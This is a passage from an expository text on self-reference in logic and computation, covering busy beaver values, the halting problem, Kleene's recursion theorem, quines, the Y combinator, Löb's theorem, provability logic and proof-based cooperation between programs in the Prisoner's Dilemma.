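Avigad also gives a proof based on total functions. It lists every program that T proves to be total and defines s(x) as 1 more than the output of the x-th program on x. If every program on the list is total, then s is total too, but the program for s is not on the list, so T does not prove it total. This argument assumes that every program T proves to be total is in fact total. T cannot prove this assumption, because it could then prove that s is total.

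### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in 1962 as a very simple example of a function that no program can compute. It is defined using Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape of zeros. There are finitely many such machines, and some halt. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

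If a program could compute BB(n), it could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running the machine for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. An upper bound on BB(n) would also work. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no computable function can be an upper bound on BB(n) for every n.

Some individual values are known, however. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó thought the four-state case "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers proved it in 2024, as *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes.

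Their proof, which the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) checks in full, covers 181,385,789 machines, enough to represent all of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly news page on this research, Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, and the proofs for the last two machines were added within two weeks.

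For six states, only lower bounds are known. The notation 10↑↑n means an exponential tower of n tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor known as mxdys raised the bound to a tower of about eleven million tens, and Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a better one followed nine days later. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* now gives a bound of 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)). The height of this tower is itself a tower of tens, whose height is a tower of eight tens.

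The machines that nobody has shown to halt or run for ever are a greater obstacle. On 30 October 2026 there were 608 of them, not counting equivalent machines, down from 964 in early September. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers. One of the remaining machines, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, it adds 2 to the counter; if the number is odd, it subtracts 1. It then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounds down, and repeats. It halts if the counter ever falls below 0. Even and odd numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the counter should keep growing and the machine should run for ever. Proving this looks about as hard as solving the Collatz problem, a notoriously difficult question about a similar rule.

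If Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms, is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents it from proving the value of BB once the number of states is large enough. A machine with enough states can search through all the proofs of ZF and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but ZF cannot prove this. If ZF could prove the value of BB for that number of states, it could check that the machine is still running after BB steps and conclude that the machine never halts, which would prove that ZF is consistent.

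In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a 7,910-state machine, the first explicit one whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the record for the smallest such machine at the end of October 2026 as 215 states. That machine is by Vladimir Reshetnikov, who wrote its computer-checked proof with Claude. Ten days before it appeared, the record was still well over 300 states. Aaronson conjectures that 20 states are enough.

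In November 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a machine with only 192 states, which someone had found with ChatGPT. It halts if and only if Quine's set theory with a universal set is inconsistent. The machine does not lower the record for ZF, because ZF is stronger and can prove that the machine runs forever.

### Is the halting function well defined?

The computer scientist Eric Hehner, in *Problems with the Halting Problem*, agrees that H cannot exist, but he thinks the proof shows nothing about computation. He compares it to the village barber, whose contradiction arises because the rule for who shaves whom is inconsistent, not because shaving is uncomputable. He thinks the definition of halting has the same flaw. To show that computability is irrelevant, he replaces H with an oracle, a device that gives correct answers without computing them. If programs can consult the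 oracle, D still leads to a contradiction.

The barber's rule, however, is supposed to determine who shaves whom, and in one case it cannot. The halting function only records what programs do, which their text and the rules of their language already determine. Each program either halts on a given input or does not, so every entry in the table has a value. D leads to a contradiction only if it is a program, and it is a program only if H is. The halting problem differs from the liar paradox in the same way, although *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (Hehner, 2020) calls it a version of that paradox.

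The oracle does not change this. An oracle that answers questions only about ordinary programs leads to no contradiction, because a D that consults it is not an ordinary program. Hehner's oracle must also answer questions about programs that consult it, and the contradiction shows that no such oracle exists, which is the halting theorem for a larger language that includes calls to the oracle.

Hehner makes a similar argument about specifications, which describe what a computer should do but need not be executable. He defines a specification d as "if d specifies halting, loop for ever; otherwise halt". In *Halting Still Standing* (2010), Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff object that he tacitly assumes this equation has a solution. The assumption is safe for programs, because if H were a program, D would be an ordinary text with some definite behaviour. But an equation between specifications may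 have no solution, just as no number satisfies x = x + 1. In their later paper, Huizing and colleagues show that their specification language can define halting for programs but not the corresponding function for its own specifications, a result that does not count against either function.

Stoddart (2017), in *Halting misconceived?*, defends Hehner with a language of three programs. Skip halts, Loop runs for ever, and S runs the halting test on itself and does the opposite of the result. No test can be right about S, so the specification of the test is inconsistent. This is correct for Stoddart's language, but the behaviour of S there depends on a test that has not yet been defined, as in the barber paradox. Stoddart also accepts Turing's β as a well-defined sequence that no program computes. The definition of β presupposes that every machine is either circle-free or circular, and anyone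 who accepts that has no good reason to doubt that every program either halts or does not.

Hehner's web page *the Halting Problem* describes a more recent position, that the inconsistency arises only when H is in the same language as the programs it checks. A program in another language might still decide halting for all of them. This is true for weak languages. Huizing and colleagues describe a language without loops but with a statement that runs forever. A program in an ordinary language can decide halting for this language, although none of the language's own programs can. It replaces each such statement with one that records "no", runs the modified program to the end, and checks whether anything was recorded.

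Writing the halting decider in a different language doesn't avoid the contradiction for full programming languages, because each can run an interpreter for any other. If a Java program could decide halting for all Python programs, a Python program could run it on its own code through a Java interpreter, then do the opposite of what the Java program predicts.

### What programs can still decide

The theorem rules out a single halting test for all programs with unlimited memory. If a program uses only n bits of memory, Stoddart notes, it has at most 2ⁿ different states. We can run it and count the steps. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never halt. The counter needs another n bits, so a version of D that includes this test would need more than n bits, and the test would not apply to it. Every real computer has limited memory, so halting is decidable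 in principle on real machines. In practice this rarely helps, since with 300 bits the count could reach about 10⁹⁰.

A program can also recognise some computations that never end. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a machine is in a loop if it returns to exactly the same configuration, with the same state, tape contents and head position, and that an observer will eventually notice the repetition. The hard cases are computations that run forever without repeating a configuration.

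Most of the methods behind the five-state proof handle such cases by overestimating what a machine can do. They look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one but no halting one, and that no step leads out of. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. For example, suppose that whenever a machine reads 0 in state A, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. The set of all configurations in state A with only zeros under the head and to its right has the required properties, so we can ignore the rest of the tape. If the search for a set fails, the method gives no answer. One technique of this kind settled over 99.87 per cent of the five-state machines that remained after simple loops were removed.

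Such a test can return "yes", "no" or "don't know" and never be wrong, but it can always be improved. Let D be a program that halts on p if the test returns "no" for p on its own text, and loops forever otherwise. Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong for D on its own text, so the test returns "don't know" and D runs forever. We can therefore improve the test by adding the answer "no" for this case. We can then build a new D for the improved test in the same way, just as adding G to a theory's axioms produces a theory with a new Gödel sentence.

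## Programs that use their own text

In the halting argument, someone has to give the program D its own text as input. Huizing and colleagues' proof of Rice's theorem needs a program that obtains its own text unaided. No program can contain a complete quotation of itself, but a program can build its full text from a part of that text, as Quine's sentence does. Stephen Kleene published the general theorem in 1938.

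### Kleene's recursion theorem

Let f be a total computable function that turns programs into programs. For example, f might delete every second line of a program or add an instruction that doubles its output.

*Recursion theorem. For every total computable function f, there is a program e that calculates the same function as the program f(e).*

So no mechanical way of rewriting programs changes the behaviour of all of them. The proof constructs e from f. (If a text is not a proper program, we count it as a program that never halts.)

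1. For each x, let d(x) be the following program: "On input z, run program x on its own text. If it halts with output y, run program y on z." To write d(x) we only have to paste x into a fixed template. So d is total and computable, even though some programs x never halt on their own text.
2. The function that sends x to f(d(x)) is then also total and computable. Let v be a program for it.
3. Let e be d(v). On input z, e first runs v on v, which halts with output f(d(v)). This is f(e), so e then runs f(e) on z. Therefore e and f(e) either give the same output on z or both run for ever.

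This is the construction from the diagonal lemma, with programs in place of formulas:

| Diagonal lemma | Recursion theorem |
|---|---|
| a formula φ(x) | a function f |
| d(n), the code of formula n applied to its own code | d(x), a program that does what the output of x on x does |
| β(x), which is φ(d(x)), with code b | v, which calculates f(d(x)) |
| ψ, whose code is d(b) | e, which is d(v) |
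| T proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝) | e and f(e) calculate the same function |

Each construction relies on the ability to insert a given number or text at a marked place in another text. Yanofsky regards this ability as the key to self-reference in both cases and asks whether its two versions are related. They are the same operation on strings, but in one case we prove things about the resulting text and in the other we run it.

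The proof of Kleene's second recursion theorem is so short that it can look like a trick. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found it, he said he just "fiddled around" with the rule for inserting inputs into programs. Moschovakis suspected that earlier results in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, had guided him. Kleene (1981) confirms this in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*. He had proved a version for the lambda calculus by July 1935 and called it "circular definition". When he later needed the theorem for partial functions, he remembered this version and found a proof less than one line long.

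Kleene stated the theorem in a form that programmers may find more natural. Take any computable function k(p, x) of a program p and an input x, and let f(p) be the program that computes k(p, x) on input x. The theorem gives a program e whose output on x is k(e, x). We can therefore write a program as if it already had its own text. Moschovakis surveys eighteen results that depend on the theorem.

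### Self-printing programs

If k(p, x) is simply p, then e prints its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine. Here is one in Python:

    s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)

The first part stores a string under the name s. This is the data. The second part, print(s%s), uses the data. In Python, the expression s%t fills the value t into the template s. The mark %r shows where the value goes and puts quotation marks round it, while %% produces a single per cent sign. In s%s, the same string is both the template and the value:

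- s= stays as it is.
- %r becomes 's=%r;print(s%%s)', the string in quotation marks.
- ;print(s%%s) becomes ;print(s%s).

Together, the three pieces are the original program. The string has a gap where its quotation belongs, rather than a copy of itself, and the second part of the program fills the gap. This works without opening the source file, as Higuchi points out about a similar program.

Once a program can build its text, it can do other things with it besides printing. For example, this program stores its own text as t and then prints the length of t:

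    s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print(len(t))';t=s%s;print(len(t))

It prints 49, the number of characters in the line. We could replace len(t) with any other calculation on t, provided we make the same change inside the string. The program D from the halting argument could obtain its text this way instead of receiving it as input.

Turing machines can also print their own descriptions. A machine may leave rough work on its tape next to the answer, so Moschovakis uses a computable function "tidy" that turns any machine into one that calculates the same function but leaves only the answer. The recursion theorem gives a machine z that outputs the description of tidy(z). Since tidy(z) calculates the same function as z, it outputs its own description and leaves nothing else on the tape.

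### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann used the same division between data and use to design a machine that builds a copy of itself. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes his first version, in which the machine floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of loose parts such as switches, girders and welding elements. It reads a description of some machine from a tape, collects the parts and assembles them. It then copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new machine. If the tape describes the constructing machine itself, the result is a second constructing machine with the same tape.

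The machine uses the tape once as instructions and once as text to copy. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, this double use avoids the infinite regress that would arise if the tape had to describe the whole offspring, including the offspring's tape, and therefore a description of that tape, and so on. Von Neumann's tape describes only the machine that reads it, and the machine copies the tape for its offspring. The Python program also uses the string s in two ways, as the template it fills in and as the text that goes into the gap.

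Von Neumann replaced the lake with an infinite grid of square cells, because specifying how parts move about on a lake is difficult and adds little to the logic. Each cell has 29 possible states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine in this grid is a pattern of cell states. The constructing machine extends an arm across blank cells and sets them one by one to the states listed on its tape. It builds the copy inactive, gives it a tape, and starts it with a pulse.

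Reproduction alone is easy. Burks describes a grid in which each cell is either on or off and turns on whenever a neighbour is on, so a single cell that is on "reproduces" itself all over the grid. Similarly, an empty Python file prints nothing and so prints itself. To exclude such cases, Burks requires that the self-reproducing machine also be able to calculate whatever a Turing machine can, and von Neumann's grid contains a machine that meets this requirement. Kleene used the recursion theorem to study these automata in 1951.

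In a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann compared the instructions for a self-reproducing automaton to a gene. According to History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*, he said that the copying mechanism "performs the fundamental act of reproduction".

### The Y combinator

The lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church introduced in the early 1930s, consists almost entirely of functions. The expression λx.M stands for the function that sends x to M. To apply it to N, we replace x in M with N, so (λx. x + 1)(4) becomes 4 + 1. Church represented numbers as functions too, with 2 as the function that applies any given function twice.

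Functions in this notation have no names, which seems to rule out the usual definition of the factorial:

    fact(n) = 1 if n = 0, otherwise n × fact(n − 1)

The definition uses the name "fact" on both sides. We can remove the circularity by making the function on the right-hand side an input:

    F = λf. λn. (1 if n = 0, otherwise n × f(n − 1))

F takes any function f and returns another function, which uses f for the value at n − 1. F itself is not recursive. The factorial is a fixed point of F, because F returns the factorial when given the factorial. So we need an expression X such that X = F(X).

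A function in the lambda calculus can take any function as its input, including itself. Applying λx. x(x) to itself gives the same expression back, so the calculation goes on for ever. To obtain a copy of F at every round, we put F in front:

1. Let w be λx. F(x(x)).
2. Apply w to itself. Replacing x with w in F(x(x)) gives F(w(w)).
3. So w(w) = F(w(w)), and w(w) is the fixed point X.

These are the steps of the general diagonal argument. The entry E(a,x) is a(x), the altered diagonal is F(x(x)), w is the label of its row, and w(w) is the place where the row meets the diagonal. Nothing in the argument depends on the particular F, so we can make F an input as well. The result is the Y combinator:

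    Y = λg. (λx. g(x(x)))(λx. g(x(x)))

For every g, Y(g) = g(Y(g)). We can now define fact as Y(F), and each use of this equation provides one more copy of F:

    fact(3) = F(fact)(3)
            = 3 × fact(2)
            = 3 × (2 × fact(1))
            = 3 × (2 × (1 × fact(0)))
            = 3 × (2 × (1 × 1))
            = 6

At n = 0, F returns 1 without using its input f, so the copying stops. But Python evaluates a function's input before calling the function, so it would keep evaluating x(x) and never call F. Replacing x(x) with λn. x(x)(n) delays the self-application until a number is supplied for n.

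The calculation also assumes that the lambda calculus can express n − 1. Church had almost convinced himself that it couldn't when Kleene brought him a definition early in 1932. The idea had come to Kleene in a dentist's office. His method starts with the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeatedly replaces (a, b, c) with (b, c, c + 1). After 2, 3 and 4 steps, the first number is 1, 2 and 3, always one less than the number of steps.

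Y gives a fixed point for every g, including negation. If "not" swaps the expressions for true and false, then Y(not) = not(Y(not)). The calculation of Y(not) never ends, so it never yields true or false, and there is no contradiction. Church originally made the lambda notation part of a system of logic, in which expressions also served as statements to prove. Kleene and Rosser showed in 1934 that this system was inconsistent, but the lambda calculus remained in use as a theory of calculation.

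### Building the factorial from finite pieces

The Y combinator shows that the factorial equation has a solution. Another method builds the solution up in stages. Start with the function f₀ that is undefined everywhere, and apply F again and again:

| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | – | – | – | – | – |
| f₁ = F(f₀) | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| f₂ = F(f₁) | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
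| f₃ = F(f₂) | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| f₄ = F(f₃) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | – |

A dash means "undefined". Each stage keeps the earlier values and adds one more. Computing fₖ needs at most k nested calls. Combining all the stages gives the factorial.

The method works because F is monotone and continuous. Monotone means that adding values to f never removes or changes a value of F(f). Continuous means that each value of F(f) depends on only finitely many values of f. Let f* be the function that combines all the stages. Each value of F(f*) depends on finitely many values of f*, which are all present at some stage fₖ, so the next stage, F(fₖ), already has that value. Hence F(f*) = f*.

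The solution is also the least one, meaning that every other solution includes its values. Any solution g extends f₀, because f₀ has no values. By monotonicity, F(g) extends F(f₀). Since F(g) is g and F(f₀) is f₁, g extends f₁. Repeating the argument shows that g extends every stage.

Without continuity, the least solution may take longer to reach. Consider sets whose members are natural numbers and possibly a star. Let H(S) contain 0, n + 1 for each number n in S, and the star if S contains every natural number. H is monotone. Starting from the empty set, the stages are {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. Together they contain all the numbers but not the star. Applying H once more adds the star, and after that nothing changes. A monotone operation always reaches a least fixed point if we allow the stages to continue past infinity in this way. Theories of truth use fixed points of this kind.

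Negation can break monotonicity, as when we replace a set of numbers with its complement. If we start from the empty set and repeat this step, we get all the numbers, then none, then all again, without ever settling on one set. The equation "f(n) = 1 if f(n) is undefined, and is undefined otherwise" has no solution for the same reason. The equation f(n) = 1 − f(n) is solved by the function that is undefined everywhere, because subtraction, like adding 1, leaves "undefined" unchanged.

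A programmer cannot accidentally write the bad kind of negation. John Myhill and John Shepherdson proved in 1955 that programs operating on functions are always monotone and continuous, and Moschovakis derives this from the recursion theorem. Suppose a program M takes programs as input and gives the same result for any two programs that calculate the same function. Suppose M outputs 5 for p, and q calculates a function that extends p's. To show that M also outputs 5 for q, we use the recursion theorem to write a program z that works with its own text:

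    z(y):
        run p on y, and at the same time run M on z
        if p halts on y, return its output
        if M outputs 5 for z, run q on y too, and return its output

If M did not output 5 for z, then z would calculate the same function as p, so M would output 5 for z, which is a contradiction. M therefore outputs 5 for z, which means that z calculates the same function as q, so M outputs 5 for q as well. Continuity can be proved with a similar program, which imitates p on input y only if M has not output 5 for that program within y steps. M must eventually output 5 for it, so the program gives values for only finitely many inputs, and these values were enough to make M output 5.

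Moschovakis also combines the two methods in one theorem. A program's definition may use both the program's text and the values of the function it calculates. Some program satisfies the definition, and its function is the least one that does so for that program's text.

### Fixed points of little use

For any computable function f that turns programs into programs, the recursion theorem guarantees a program e that behaves the same way as f(e), though the two programs may differ. If programs are numbers and f(n) is n + 1, no number equals its successor, as Higuchi notes, but the theorem still gives two programs with consecutive numbers that compute the same function. Which function they compute depends on how the programs are numbered.

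The fixed point need not be unique. If f leaves every program unchanged, every program is a fixed point. In that case, the one that the proof constructs never halts, because it runs v on v to obtain its own text, then runs that text, which runs v on v again. Recursive definitions can also have many solutions. For example, every constant function satisfies g(n) = g(n + 1), and the least solution is the function that is undefined everywhere.

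Sometimes every fixed point is useless. For example, if f(p) is the program that runs p and adds 1 to its output, any fixed point of f must run forever on every input. Kleene regarded it as a strength of the theorem that it separates whether a function is computable from which inputs it has a value for. A function defined in terms of itself is always computable, but it may not have a value for any input.

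The proof gives a mechanical way to construct e from f, but there is none for finding out whether e halts. For any program p and input x, let f turn every program into one that ignores its own input and runs p on x. A fixed point of f halts if and only if p halts on x, and no program can decide this for every p and x.

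## Self-reference without negation

All the contradictions so far have involved negation. The liar sentence contains the word "not", and the program D does the opposite of what H predicts. In 1942 the American logician Haskell Curry found a paradox that needs no negation. In its best-known form, F is any sentence, such as "all numbers are prime", and C is the sentence "If this sentence is true, then F". We can then prove F in six steps.

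1. Suppose that C is true.
2. By the T-schema, what C says holds. So if C is true, then F.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give F.
4. We have derived F from the supposition that C is true. So, without any supposition, if C is true, then F.
5. The statement in step 4 is C itself. By the T-schema, C is true.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give F.

The argument works for every F, so it proves everything. It is just as unacceptable when F is true, because we cannot learn a fact about prime numbers just by writing down a sentence that mentions it.

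Besides the T-schema, the argument uses two rules about "if". Steps 3 and 6 use modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Step 4 uses conditional proof, which turns a derivation of q from the supposition p into a proof of "if p, then q". Steps 2 and 3 both use the supposition that C is true, first to obtain the conditional and then to apply it. Contraction is the principle that allows this repeated use. Anyone who keeps the T-schema for C has to restrict one of these principles, and a later section describes logics that do so.

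Curry's own version was about properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), versions about sets and truth followed in the 1950s. For sets, let c be the set of all sets x such that, if x is a member of itself, then F. Then c is a member of itself if and only if the conditional "if c is a member of itself, then F" holds. The same six steps prove F, so Russell's paradox can also be stated without the word "not".

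### Why removing "not" does not help

In classical logic, "if p, then F" is false only when p is true and F is false. So when F is false, "if p, then F" has the same truth value as "not p". A language without a word for negation can therefore still express negation if it has "if" and one false sentence. In the diagonal argument, "if …, then F" reverses a sentence's truth value, just as "not" would.

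This might suggest that we could avoid Curry's paradox by adopting a logic with a weaker negation. But the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1955 that Russell's paradox uses only those properties of "not" that it shares with "if". There are two:

- If p implies "not p", then "not p" holds.
- "p" and "not p" together imply F.

Both remain correct when we replace "not p" with "if p, then F". The first then follows from contraction and conditional proof, and the second is modus ponens.

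A logic can therefore cope with the liar and still fail on a Curry sentence. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a logic with three truth values, 0, ½ and 1, in which "not p" has the value 1 minus that of p. "If p, then q" has the value 1 if q is at least as true as p, and otherwise 1 minus the difference. For an F with the value 0, this gives:

| value of p | 0 | ½ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
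| not p | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| if p, then F | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| if p, then (if p, then F) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The value ½ works for the liar sentence because "not" leaves it unchanged, and it also works for C. But no value works for "If this sentence is true, then, if it is true, F", because every entry in the last row differs from the value of p above it. Moh Shaw-Kwei discovered this problem in 1954. A year later, Peter Geach concluded that anyone who wants to keep the naive view of truth must change the rules for "if" as well as those for "not".

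### Löb's theorem

If we replace truth with provability, Curry's argument becomes the proof of a theorem. As before, T is PA or an extension of it whose axioms a program can recognise, and Prov(φ) is short for Prov(⌜φ⌝).

*Löb's theorem. If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.*

Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → φ gives a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ). So ψ amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The proof uses the derivability conditions D1 to D3, which we needed for Gödel's second theorem.

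1. T proves ψ → (Prov(ψ) → φ). By D1 and D2, T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ) → φ).
2. By D2 again, T proves Prov(ψ) → (Prov(Prov(ψ)) → Prov(φ)).
3. By D3, T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ)). Together with step 2, this gives Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
4. By hypothesis, T proves Prov(φ) → φ. So T proves Prov(ψ) → φ.
5. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. By D1, T proves Prov(ψ).
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

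Steps 4 to 6 repeat the end of Curry's argument, but we reach step 4 differently. Curry's argument used the T-schema to go from "C is true" to C, whereas the theory T cannot in general derive ψ from Prov(ψ). It can only derive Prov(φ), as in step 3, and then needs the hypothesis to derive φ. The T-schema provides the corresponding step for every sentence, so Curry's argument proves every sentence. In Löb's theorem, we have to establish the step from Prov(φ) to φ separately for each φ.

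By the theorem, T proves Prov(φ) → φ only if it also proves φ, in which case the conditional follows trivially. This is surprising because the conditional is true for every φ if T is sound, so one might expect T to prove it for many sentences that T leaves undecided. If a mathematician showed within PA that a conjecture is true if PA proves it, it would follow that PA proves the conjecture.

Gödel's second theorem is the case in which φ is 0 = 1. The sentence Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. Here ψ is equivalent to ¬Prov(ψ), so ψ is a Gödel sentence, just as C is a liar sentence when F is a contradiction.

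We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ. If we add ¬φ to T as an axiom, the new theory proves ¬Prov(φ), which is equivalent to its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the new theory is therefore inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

### Henkin's sentence

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable in T. The diagonal lemma gives such a sentence H, for which T proves H ↔ Prov(H).

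H resembles the truth-teller, "This sentence is true". H is true if T proves it and false if T does not, and neither possibility looks contradictory. But T proves Prov(H) → H, which is one half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves H. No similar argument determines whether the truth-teller is true or false.

Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) at first applied the method only to Henkin's sentence. An anonymous referee, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as Henkin, suggested stating the general theorem and noticed that the proof leads to a paradox in ordinary language, the argument about C.

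Löb's proof works for any formula that satisfies D1 to D3, which helps explain Kreisel's finding that the answer depends on the formula for provability. The formula Prov′, which does not count a proof if a proof of the negation has a smaller code, does not satisfy all three. T refutes both 0 = 1 and Prov′(0 = 1), so it proves them equivalent. By the equivalence criterion, 0 = 1 is therefore a refutable sentence that asserts its own provability in the sense of Prov′. Prov′ also has a provable fixed point, 0 = 0, because T proves both 0 = 0 and Prov′(0 = 0).

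### Provability logic

*The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) describes how this exchange led to provability logic, which studies what theories can prove about provability while ignoring codes and numbers. Formulas in this logic consist of letters such as p and q, the symbols ⊥ for a contradiction and ⊤ for a trivial truth, the usual logical connectives, and a box. □A means that T proves A, so Con(T) is written ¬□⊥.

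The standard system, GL, is named after Gödel and Löb. It contains all truths of propositional logic and two further principles:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

Its rules are modus ponens and the rule that if A is a theorem, so is □A. The second principle is Löb's theorem stated inside T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it first appeared in this form in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not mention arithmetic.

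In 1976 the American mathematician Robert Solovay proved that a formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic and □ with Prov. A program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, but no program can do the same for PA.

The sentences of Gödel, Henkin and Löb are solutions to equations in this language. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that every equation of a certain kind has a solution that does not mention itself.

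*De Jongh–Sambin theorem. Suppose that every p in the formula A(p) is inside a box. Then there is a formula B without p, using only letters that occur in A(p), such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent.*

When p is the only letter, we can find the solution by calculating truth values at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. □A is true at a stage exactly when A is true at all earlier stages. At stage 0 there are no earlier stages, so every □A is true there, even □⊥. Two formulas without letters are equivalent in GL exactly when they agree at every stage.

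| | stage 0 | stage 1 | stage 2 | later stages | solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | |
| p, if p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p, if p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p, if p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false | □⊥ |

One example is p ↔ ¬□p. At stage 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every later stage, □p is false because p was false at stage 0, so p is true. These truth values are the opposite of the row for □⊥, so the solution is ¬□⊥. This agrees with the earlier result that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of T.

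The equation p ↔ □p describes Henkin's sentence, which is provable and therefore equivalent to ⊤. A sentence p with p ↔ □¬p asserts that T refutes p, and it is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that T is inconsistent. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including ¬p, so □⊥ implies p. Conversely, suppose p, which means □¬p. By D3, T proves □¬p. Since T also proves that □¬p is equivalent to p, it proves p as well as ¬p, so □⊥ holds. If T is sound, p is false, but T does not refute it.

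The table also shows why p has to be inside a box. The value of □p at each stage depends only on p's values at earlier stages, so the equation determines p one stage at a time. Without boxes, the liar's equation, p ↔ ¬p, has no solution at any stage, and the truth-teller's equation, p ↔ p, allows either value at every stage.

The theorem also covers equations with other letters. Löb's sentence satisfies ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), and the solution is □φ → φ. To check this, we substitute the solution for ψ on the right, which gives □(□φ → φ) → φ. By Löb's theorem and its converse, □(□φ → φ) is equivalent to □φ, so we get □φ → φ again. The sentence we constructed with the diagonal lemma is thus equivalent to the hypothesis of Löb's theorem.

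The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that self-reference is not really necessary. This is true for anything the language of the provability logic GL can express, but that language cannot express which of two proofs comes first. GL's fixed-point theorem therefore does not cover Rosser's sentence, which states that every proof of it comes after a proof of its negation.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

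Löb's theorem has an application in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

The players could instead submit programs that read each other's text before choosing. The recursion theorem lets a program compare its own text with its opponent's, so it can be written to cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against every other program. Two copies then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one of the copies would make both defect.

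*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

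1. From the programs' texts, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

The proofs the two programs search for therefore exist, so both programs find them and cooperate. The programs need not have the same text or even use the same theory. For example, a FairBot that uses PA with the added axiom Con(PA) cooperates with one that uses PA with ¬Con(PA).

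The result depends more on what the programs try to prove than on whether they cooperate by default. Swapping cooperation and defection in FairBot gives a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When two of these programs play each other, the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues so designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with a program that always cooperates. For the added proof, it must use PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because PA does not prove the false statement that this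 program cooperates, and PA could not prove that FairBot defects without proving its own consistency.

These results assume that each program receives the other's true text and can search through all proofs. The guarantee that FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it also assumes that what PA proves about the programs' behavior is true. Two FairBots cooperate even without this assumption, because the argument shows directly that the proofs they search for exist.

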